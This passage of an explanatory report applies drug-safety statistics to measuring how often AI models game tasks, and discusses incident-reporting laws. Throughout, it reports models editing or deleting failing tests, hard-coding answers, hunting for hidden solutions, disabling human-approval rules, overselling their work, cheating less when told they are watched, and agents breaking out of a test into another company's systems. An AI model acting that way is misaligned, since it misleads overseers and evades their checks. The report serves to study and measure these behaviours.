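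William Inman, who listed the reasons why doctors fail to report, also designed a way around the problem. In prescription-event monitoring, which his unit in Southampton began in the early 1980s, researchers used dispensed prescriptions to identify the first patients to receive a new drug, typically more than 10,000. Months later they sent each patient's doctor a form asking for every medical event since the first prescription. A broken leg counted, because the drug might have made the patient dizzy. Doctors no longer had to suspect that the drug had caused an event, but many never returned the form.

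The FDA's Sentinel System does something similar with electronic records. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, and each organisation runs it on its own records and returns only the counts. The counts don't depend on anyone suspecting a drug, because an insurer pays for a hospital stay either way. The diagnosis codes behind the counts can be wrong, though, as the rotavirus researchers found when they read the charts.

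Such a count can differ widely from the reports, as it did for the blood thinner dabigatran. After approving the drug in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. It then used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, a much older alternative. There were 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of use with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and probably saw little reason to report it.

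That comparison had a known denominator, which removed the reporting problem, but it was still confounded because it didn't adjust for age or illness. FDA researchers later matched about 134,000 elderly patients and found far fewer brain bleeds with dabigatran than with warfarin, but about 28% more gastrointestinal bleeding.

### What it means to find no cases

If each patient has a probability p of suffering an event, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of no events is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three, used in an earlier calculation about an absence of reports.

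If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that limit is correct but ten times higher than the true rate. Researchers would need 30,000 patients without a case to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence.

The rule of three also applies to AI tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran a small language model 36 times on coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and it never hid its failure. The rule gives a 95% upper limit of 3/36, or 8.3%, on the rate of hidden failures, and the exact formula gives 8.0%, so the result is compatible with a hidden failure in one run out of 13. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the rule assumes independent trials and the tasks came from only six templates.

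In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step data-processing and programming tasks in which they could take shortcuts. In one task, the model had to search a large log file, and a nearby folder contained the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts, which by the rule of three puts their rates below about 1.3%. On harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant, but none of the 13 models took shortcuts less often on the harder versions. An upper limit from the rule of three applies only to tasks like those in the sample.

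Some of Thaman's smaller percentages are hard to reconcile with the stated design. Each model attempted 10 six-step instances from each of four task families, which makes 60 scored steps per family. The smallest possible nonzero rate would be 1.7%, yet one model has a rate of 0.4% in one family. The large differences between models, whose rates range from 0% to 13.9%, are more trustworthy than the exact values near zero.

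### Gaming rates in controlled tests

METR's June 2025 post on reward hacking gave an early measurement of cheating with a full count of runs. METR reviewed runs of OpenAI's o3 on two suites of tasks and found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on one and 39 of 128 (about 30%) on the other. The second suite consisted of AI research tasks in which the model could see the code that calculated its score, which probably explains much of the gap. The combined rate is 3.9% if the runs are pooled and about 16% if the suites are weighted equally, so it depends on METR's mix of tasks as much as on o3.

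The hard part of such a count is deciding which runs cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function to return 2 while one test passes only if it returns 3. They told the models to follow the specification, so any run that passed the tests had cheated.

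OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a suite based on real software projects and 2.9% (3 of 103) in a suite based on short programming puzzles. Both figures are for versions with a single altered test. Tool access also differed, since the model had a full set of tools in the software suite and none in the puzzle suite.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions on puzzles where two tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with the loosest wording and on 1% with wording that told it to stop and point out flawed tests. The loosest wording asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating may have been an attempt to obey contradictory instructions. But the model still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles when the wording didn't mention passing all the tests.

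Ghosh ran the puzzle suite on three newer models, this time with tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). Sonnet cheated on 43% of the 90 tasks with one altered test and on none of the other 90, in which two tests contradicted each other. No model passed any of the contradictory tasks. Sonnet's overall rate therefore depends on the mix of the two kinds of task.

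*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model acts as a salesperson who can reach a quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and a loose check will accept an invented summary. Every frontier model tested gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4) had the lowest.

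Two of the settings tested by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include something like a placebo group. In one, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating its performance. They measured how much more often the model left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, which separates gaming from accidental omissions. But they counted negative differences as zero, which pushes the estimate up. If a model left out the link 10% of the time for both groups, with 100 conversations in each, chance alone would produce an average gaming rate of about 1.7%.

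The table collects results for o3 from three of these sources.

| Test | Condition | Share of runs or tasks in which o3 gamed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 post, first suite | Standard | 0.7% |
| METR's 2025 post, AI research tasks | Scoring code visible | About 30% |
| Thaman | Standard tasks | 11.8% |
| Thaman | Harder versions | 19.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues, software projects | Contradictory tests | 49% |
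| Zhong and colleagues, software projects | The same, but the model may ask for human help | 12% |
| Zhong and colleagues, puzzles | Contradictory tests, strict wording | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, puzzles | Contradictory tests, loose wording | Over 85% |

The gaming rates for o3 differ by a factor of more than 100, so anyone who quotes one has to say which tasks, instructions and tools produced it. Similarly, a doctor who quotes a side-effect rate has to say which patients took the drug and at what dose.

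Comparisons between models on identical tasks are more useful than the absolute rates. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The gaming rate was 0.6% for the model trained with little reinforcement learning and 13.9% for the one trained heavily with it.

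Both results suggest that reinforcement learning is a cause, but other parts of the training differed too, and the additional training made the models more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models made too little progress in the data-entry setting to have a chance to cheat.

Results differ on whether models game harder tasks more often. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, gave models 20 tasks from large software projects and checked whether they tried to find the official solution in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer. Gui had removed the solutions, but nearly every model still searched for them, though attempts were rare on easy problems. Thaman also found more gaming on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

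The difference probably comes from what was difficult in each test. Harder tasks in Thaman's test took more effort to complete honestly, but the shortcut stayed as easy as before. ImpossibleBench's tasks could not be solved honestly at all, and a more complicated program makes it harder to work out how to cheat.

### How cheating changed a model's score

Gaming also corrupts other measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

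| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Trial statisticians have a similar problem with patients who drop out. Ignoring them biases the result if the sickest patients were the most likely to leave. Discarding the cheating runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. Counting those runs as failures probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

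### Coding agents in ordinary use

Controlled tests show what a model does with tasks that researchers chose. To find out what happens in ordinary work, researchers have to read records of that work, including the sessions nobody complained about. The clearest example so far is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems. The paper examined about 8,600 sessions.

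It looked for two behaviours. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, such as by disabling automatic tests or skipping a required review. In overselling, the agent describes its work to the user as better than the evidence supports. Both overlap with gaming. An agent that loosens a failing test to make it pass has gamed the test, but one that skips a check out of habit may only be careless.

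A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session using a long rubric. It marked a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required a human to approve its changes, added those changes to the main code, and switched the rule back on.

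| | Public sessions (SWE-chat) | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Monitor evasion, all | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Overselling, all | 34.7% | 5.7% |

The 0.0% is rounded, so it could mean no cases or one. If there were none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of about 1 in 1,200. If there was one, the upper limit is about 1 in 770. Either way, chance can't explain the difference from the other rate of 1.9% (about 95 sessions).

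The two sets of sessions come from different people doing different work. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathers sessions from public code repositories whose developers had opted into a tool that publishes their agents' transcripts. It describes these developers as early adopters who may not represent users in general. The other sessions come from Transluce's staff. Researchers who study AI misbehaviour may give their agents less freedom or correct them sooner, but Transluce did not test this.

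The rate also depends on opportunity, since an agent can evade a check only if there is one, and Transluce notes that many coding sessions require no review. One user supplied 41 of the severe cases in the public data, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Without those 41 cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%, or to slightly above that if the user's other sessions were also removed. Ordinary confidence intervals treat every session as independent, so they understate how much the result depends on which users are in the dataset.

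Differences in opportunity probably don't explain the whole gap. Agents can oversell their work in almost any session, with or without review rules, yet overselling was six times as common in the public data. The gap for monitor evasion was 21-fold, so review rules may account for part of it, and differences in users, tasks and models for the rest.

The closing summary in Transluce's post applies the 1.9% rate to all 8,600 sessions, although it was measured only on the public ones. The pooled rate would be about 1.1%, but it is no better as an estimate for coding agents in general, because it depends on how many of its own sessions Transluce contributed.

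Developers could do far better, since they hold the records of everything their models do for customers. The same judge could run on each company's logs and return only counts, as Sentinel does with insurers. So far, the public has mostly seen individual incidents. METR praises OpenAI for extensively monitoring its internal use of models, and OpenAI shared incidents from that monitoring with METR. But METR's post doesn't give the number of sessions monitored, so readers can't calculate a rate from the incidents.

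### How a judge's mistakes distort a rare rate

Any count of this kind inherits the errors of whoever reads the transcripts. Epidemiologists describe a test's errors with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes. The observed rate combines the two:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

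Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Transluce checked cases by hand while it refined the rubric, but it did not publish its judge's sensitivity or specificity. If these were 80% and 99%, the observed 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.1% (0.009 ÷ 0.79). Among 10,000 sessions, 114 would contain a severe case, and the judge would flag 91 of them. It would also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,886, so more than half of the 190 flagged sessions would be false alarms.

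| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate behind an observed 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 1.8% |

At a specificity of 98.1%, false alarms alone would produce the whole observed rate of 1.9%. False alarms distort the rates of common behaviours much less. With a sensitivity of 80%, the observed 34.7% for overselling corresponds to a true rate of about 43%, whether the specificity is 99.9% or 99%.

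In the second dataset, the judge flagged at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions as severe monitor evasion. With a specificity of 99%, it would have wrongly flagged about 37, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is implausible for those sessions. The judge could be less accurate on the public sessions, because they may contain more review rules, and misreading such rules presumably causes most false alarms.

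Other researchers have measured how well such judges work. Ghosh's judge, Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheating runs and flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. If all five were false alarms, the judge's specificity would be 97.5%, too low for measuring a rate near 2%. But Ghosh found something odd in all five, and in three the agent had bent its code to fit a faulty test that nobody had altered on purpose. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that most of the runs their judge flagged on unaltered tasks were real cheating. False alarms are hard to measure when supposedly honest runs include some gaming.

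Sensitivity depends heavily on the type of task. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on software projects. The judge missed some cheats because agents had justified them as ways of keeping old code working. At 42% sensitivity, there are about 2.4 real cases for every one detected. Ordinary coding sessions resemble the software projects more than the puzzles, so the 80% sensitivity in the worked example may be too high.

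To measure these errors, researchers need transcripts whose correct labels they already know. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, because the lack of public examples had made it hard to check its monitors' accuracy. Studying rare behaviours takes very large collections. To show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.19%, a tenth of the rate Transluce observed, researchers would have to run it on about 1,600 clean transcripts without a false alarm.

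They can also check the judge on the data they are studying by reading samples of the sessions it flagged and the sessions it passed. Thaman read 50 of each, and found that three of the flagged runs were not gaming and that none of the passed runs were. By the rule of three, though, finding none in 50 still allows up to 6% of the passed runs to contain gaming. Because the average measured rate was only 6.5%, the true average could be nearly twice as high. Someone checking Transluce's data could read all 95 or so flagged sessions and 500 of the others. If the 500 contained no severe case, at most about 30 would remain undetected in the whole dataset.

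Judge errors also distort trends. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a rise in the observed rate from 1.9% to 2.8% looks like an increase of about half, but the true rate would have doubled, from 1.1% to 2.3%. Subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the false alarms if the judge is equally accurate on both models' transcripts. The judge would be less accurate on a newer model that gave more plausible excuses.

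### How the tests differ from drug trials

Drug trials can make a drug look safer than it is in ordinary use because they exclude many of the patients most at risk. Gaming tests usually make gaming look more common than it is in ordinary use. Gui selected tasks that were hard enough to provoke cheating, and no task in ImpossibleBench has an honest solution. Rates from such tests are closer to the rate of rashes among patients with a known allergy than to the rate among all patients.

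Researchers can use a rate of this kind to estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use if they know how often the situation arises. Suppose one coding task in 200 has a test that contradicts its specification. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of such tasks in Ghosh's study, so it would cheat in this way on about 0.2% of all coding tasks. The 1 in 200 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. The estimate also leaves out every other way to cheat.

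Test awareness may instead lower the measured rates. Patients in a blinded trial know they are in a trial but not whether they are taking the drug. A model may recognise that its task is a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Ghosh found only one remark showing such recognition in 570 transcripts, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few. Both counts are minimums, because models don't write down everything that affects their output and companies often publish only part of the reasoning.

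When Ghosh added a sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, its cheating fell from 22 of 60 tasks to 8. Models that treat an unannounced test as observed might cheat less by a similar amount, and the test would then understate how often they cheat when unobserved.

Measured rates can also miss gaming that nobody detects. Clinical trial investigators examine every patient on a schedule, so they rarely miss a heart attack. ImpossibleBench comes close to that standard, because a passing score proves that the model cheated. In most other tests and in ordinary use, the measured rate falls when models successfully conceal their gaming. METR writes that it could become more concerned about future models if they misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. It says this is impossible to check in an ordinary evaluation before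 release, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Asking a model for a report may be enough to reveal simple cheating. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats while they worked, and mostly produced no text for the user. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they disclosed all 52, and Haiku 5.5 also disclosed all of its own. These cheats were plain tricks in short programs, and a model that hides its work more carefully may not disclose its cheating when asked.

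Gaming tests also have an advantage over many drug studies, because researchers can give every model the same tasks. Data from ordinary use lack this advantage. Transluce warns against comparing the models in its results, since people gave each one different work. Drug studies have the same problem when sicker patients receive the newer drug.

### Where the measurements agree with the lists

Krakovna and colleagues claimed in 2020 that gaming was common, and the tests support that claim for the situations they cover. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study, all the frontier models gamed in most settings. In Thaman's study, 11 of 13 models took shortcuts on the standard tasks, and the other two did so on the harder tasks.

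The lists overstate how severe cases typically are. In METR's incident list, more than half of the cases combine overreach with deception. In the public sessions, Transluce's judge rated about 13% of the monitor evasion and about 5% of the overselling as severe. The definitions differ, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a larger share of severe cases in a list of cases chosen for their interest.

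The lists also overrepresent inventive tricks. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's study were ordinary: the model added a special case to its program to satisfy the faulty test. Zhong and colleagues found more elaborate methods in OpenAI's models, such as redefining what "equal" means so that a comparison always succeeds, but the Claude models they tested mostly just edited the tests, against instructions.

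User posts on X greatly understate the amount of misbehaviour if the public sessions are representative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents in five months. At the public sessions' rate of 1.9%, a million coding sessions would contain about 19,000 severe cases of monitor evasion alone, and agents probably handled many more sessions in that period. The rate in Transluce's own sessions was far lower, at one case in 3,671, so ten million sessions would contain about 2,700. The posts could therefore represent a quarter of the severe cases or far less than a twentieth, depending on which sessions are more typical.

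## What a reporting system must record to support a frequency claim

The share of severe cases that reach X is uncertain because nobody recorded how many sessions the people posting there had run or how closely they had checked them. These details are hard to recover a year later, so anyone who wants a collection to support a frequency claim has to gather them when each case arrives.

### The fields of a usable record

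The table lists the fields a gaming case would need. The entries describe an invented case in which a coding agent deleted a test that its program kept failing.

| Field | Invented entry | Analysis it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version of 3 March | Comparing versions and matching each case to the right exposure |
| Objective as written | "Make all tests in this folder pass" | Telling gaming from a mistake, and repairing the flaw for a rerun |
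| Behaviour | Deleted the failing test, then reported success | Applying a case definition and finding duplicates |
| How someone noticed it | A reviewer read every run that week | Estimating the reporting probability |
| Date of the event | 9 March | Counting the case in the right period |
| Date of the report | 20 May | Correcting for late reports and spotting a backlog after publicity |
| Result of a rerun | Deleted the test in 7 of 10 reruns, and in 0 of 10 after the team said that deleted tests count as failures | Judging whether the flaw caused the behaviour |
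| Runs in which it could have occurred | 400 runs with tests that the agent could edit | Calculating a rate for this project |

This is much more than drug regulators ask for, since none of the four elements of a valid drug report concerns exposure.

The exact wording of the objective is worth recording because small changes to it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on impossible puzzles from 92% to 1%. From a paraphrase such as "we asked it to fix the program", an assessor could not tell whether the agent had exploited its instructions or ignored them.

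Recording how each case was noticed helps in interpreting trends. Suppose a collection receives 50 cases one year and 100 the next. If the extra 50 all come from users who happened to notice something odd, growing attention could explain the increase. If they come from teams that read every run in both years and did about as many runs in each, gaming has probably become more common.

Even if every report states the number of runs, a collection can overstate how often gaming happens, because reports come only from projects that had a case. Suppose five teams each report one case in 200 runs. Together they had 5 cases in 1,000 runs, or 0.5%. If another 45 teams also did 200 runs each, saw no gaming and filed no report, the rate across all 50 teams is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. The collection therefore also needs some way to get run counts from projects that saw no gaming.

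### Sites that log every run

Public-health agencies use sentinel sites to estimate how common flu-like illness is among patients. A set of clinics agrees to report each week how many patients they saw and how many had a flu-like illness, and the agency divides the second number by the first. The FDA's Sentinel System has a similar name but uses existing records.

For gaming, a few companies and research groups could agree to log every run of a certain kind, such as coding tasks with editable tests, and to review all of them against one case definition. If they log 40,000 runs in a month and find 60 cases, the rate is 0.15%. Reviewing a random tenth of the runs would take less work, but they would find only about six cases, and the rate would be much less certain.

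The sites could also help estimate the reporting probability for everyone else. Suppose a public collection received 3 of the 60 cases, which is 5%, and also holds 90 reports from elsewhere. Dividing 90 by 5% suggests about 1,800 events outside the sites. With only 3 matches, chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 650 to 8,700. The true number is probably toward the high end, because people at monitored sites are more likely to report than people elsewhere. The comparison is more useful if analysts repeat it every year, because they can then see whether the reporting probability has stayed steady enough to compare report counts over time.

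The choice of sites strongly affects the estimate. Transluce found far less monitor evasion in its own sessions than in the public ones, so a scheme made up of safety researchers would produce a misleadingly low number. Organisers would have to recruit sites from each main type of use and weight the results by how common each type is.

Medicine has a working model in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the linked medical records that provided the true rates for the VAERS comparison. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that testing its data as they arrive detects problems faster. Analysts who do this need a stricter threshold than usual, because weekly tests at the 5% level would raise a false alarm in far more than 5% of years.

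### Registers that teams join in advance

A prospective register also collects uneventful cases, but it records them by project rather than by site. Doctors use such registers to study drugs in pregnancy. After a woman takes a drug, they enrol her before anyone knows how the pregnancy will turn out, because a mother whose baby has a birth defect is far more likely to come forward afterwards than one whose baby is healthy.

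A team that joined a gaming register would record at the start which model and objective it was using, which runs would count, and how it would check them. At the end it would report the number of runs and the number of gaming cases, even if there were none. The example below uses an invented register of 50 projects with 500 runs each.

| Project | Runs in which gaming was possible | Runs with gaming | Share |
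|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| B | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| C | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| D | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| E | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 45 other projects | 22,500 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 25,000 | 500 | 2% |

Gaming occurred in 5 of 50 projects, or 10%. A common formula for the 95% interval around a share p of n projects is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 5 of 50 registered projects had gaming, and these projects are typical, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate among similar projects is 4.3% to 21.4%. To halve its width, the register would need about four times as many projects.

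The rate per run is 2%. Treating all 25,000 runs as independent gives an interval of 1.8% to 2.2%, which is much too narrow because project A supplied 400 of the 500 cases. Without project A, the rate would be 0.4%. A better method is to have a program draw 50 projects at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate, thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results ranges from roughly 0.1% to 5.5%. Other developers could reasonably conclude that gaming affects at most a few per cent of runs in work like this, and that the figure depends mainly on whether they have a project like A.

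Dropouts can make a register's frequency estimate unreliable. Suppose 55 teams enrol, five never send a final report, and five of the other 50 report gaming. The rate per project is 5 in 55, or 9%, if none of the missing teams had gaming, and 10 in 55, or 18%, if all of them did. A team that finds an embarrassing flaw in its own scoring has a motive not to report it, so the organisers must follow up on missing reports and publish both figures.

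Teams that volunteer may also write more careful objectives than other teams. The register's rate would then understate the rate for the whole field, but it would still be a real rate for a known group, which no existing collection can provide.

### Duty and choice in medicine

Sentinel sites and registers depend on volunteers. An alternative is to make reporting compulsory, as US drug law does for companies but mostly not for clinicians. Gailmard and colleagues trace the companies' duty to amendments of 1962. The law also protects clinicians from civil liability when they report voluntarily. Compulsory reports can far outnumber voluntary ones. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of reporting in nine US industries, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch system come from device makers, who are required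 to file them.

A drug company can report only the problems it hears about, but an AI developer can read its own model's logs without waiting for a user to complain. Requiring developers to look for gaming, as well as report it, could therefore uncover far more than the duty on drug companies does.

Voluntary reporting can capture most events. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator, although reporting was mainly voluntary. At least ten other systems fed the main one, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and extra detail on another 7%. Gaming is often easy to miss, unlike a collision with a bird, and it is often the fault of whoever wrote the objective, while pilots are rarely at fault for a collision.

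### AI reporting laws in late 2026

No AI law asks for anything like the full record above. The main ones apply to companies, and each begins with a serious incident.

| Rule | Who must report | What | Who receives it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models ("systemic risk") | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No duty |
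| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, in effect from December 2027 | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state | No duty |

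None of these duties requires a figure for exposure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which obliges providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. The AI Office could argue that this includes the number of tasks a model handled, but the wording does not require it. A company with no incidents sends no report, so the authorities would not learn how many tasks its models handled without incident.

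Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The European Commission's page on its draft guidance still gives the earlier date of August 2026. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so even once Article 73 applies, it will not cover most of the gaming in this report's examples. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

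Both articles set a high threshold. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of the reporting duty, much like signal detection in drug safety. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the guidance assumes a single failure by a single system and overlooks harm that builds up over many occurrences. This objection applies well to gaming. If an agent invents a small figure in each of 10,000 business reports, the total damage may be large, but no single report would reach the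 threshold.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. An analysis for the California Assembly sets out what counts as such an incident. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and loss of control both count if they lead to death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts. The category closest to gaming is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that deletes a failing test and reports success would not qualify.

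One gaming-related incident was serious enough to test these laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that the incident was reportable under EU law and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. A count of incidents reported in California for 2026 would therefore omit the best-known case of that year.

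OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would raise the reporting probability, because companies would have to look for such conduct, but it still wouldn't cover ordinary cheating on tests.

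Outsiders will see very little of what companies do report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. California exempts the reports from its public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and gives the governor and legislature a yearly summary without company names. The advocacy group ARI adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, even the state won't know what share of incidents companies report to it.

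California has yet to decide how to triage incident information, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. The report also notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. A field for the number of comparable runs would be easy to include in a reporting form now, but harder to add once several states have built their own forms.

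### Two proposals for wider reporting

Gailmard and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events and anyone could voluntarily report lesser ones. Most gaming would fall into the voluntary tier, where the reporting probability is unknown. They concede that reports cannot convey the size of a risk without base rates, such as how widely a model is used or how often people give it a certain type of prompt. But elsewhere they suggest that the reports may show that some harms are less numerous than expected, which overlooks under-reporting.

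Wei and Heim identify a conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for the two purposes, and see particular value in near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Most gaming is harmless, so a scheme for near misses would suit it better than any of the laws in the table.

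NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the aviation regulator. It removes reporters' names and has received over two million reports since 1975. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The system has found many hazards, but its reports can't show how often those hazards occur, because crews don't report uneventful flights.

### Objections

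Cost is the most practical objection. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, as Gailmard and colleagues note, and a large volume of minor reports would overwhelm an office of that size. But a frequency claim doesn't require a separate narrative of every case. Each month, a developer could report the number of runs and the number of cases for each model version, with full records for a random sample. Duplicate requirements also add to the cost. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

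Companies also worry about confidentiality, because competitors could learn from a count of runs how much customers use a product. An agency could pool several companies' totals before publishing them, but the public could then not compare the companies. Promises of secrecy may not be enough to persuade companies to join. The US railway regulator copied the aviation system and had NASA run the new one too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, given how fiercely they compete and how little they disclose about their models.

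Liability discourages people from recording incidents as well as from reporting them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave a sentinel site without the logs it depends on. According to act legal, the Commission tries to reassure companies in its template for Article 55 reports that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

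Exemptions can also keep relevant cases from being reported. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An exemption for behaviour during testing, like the one in SB 53, could tempt a developer to label much of its work as testing.

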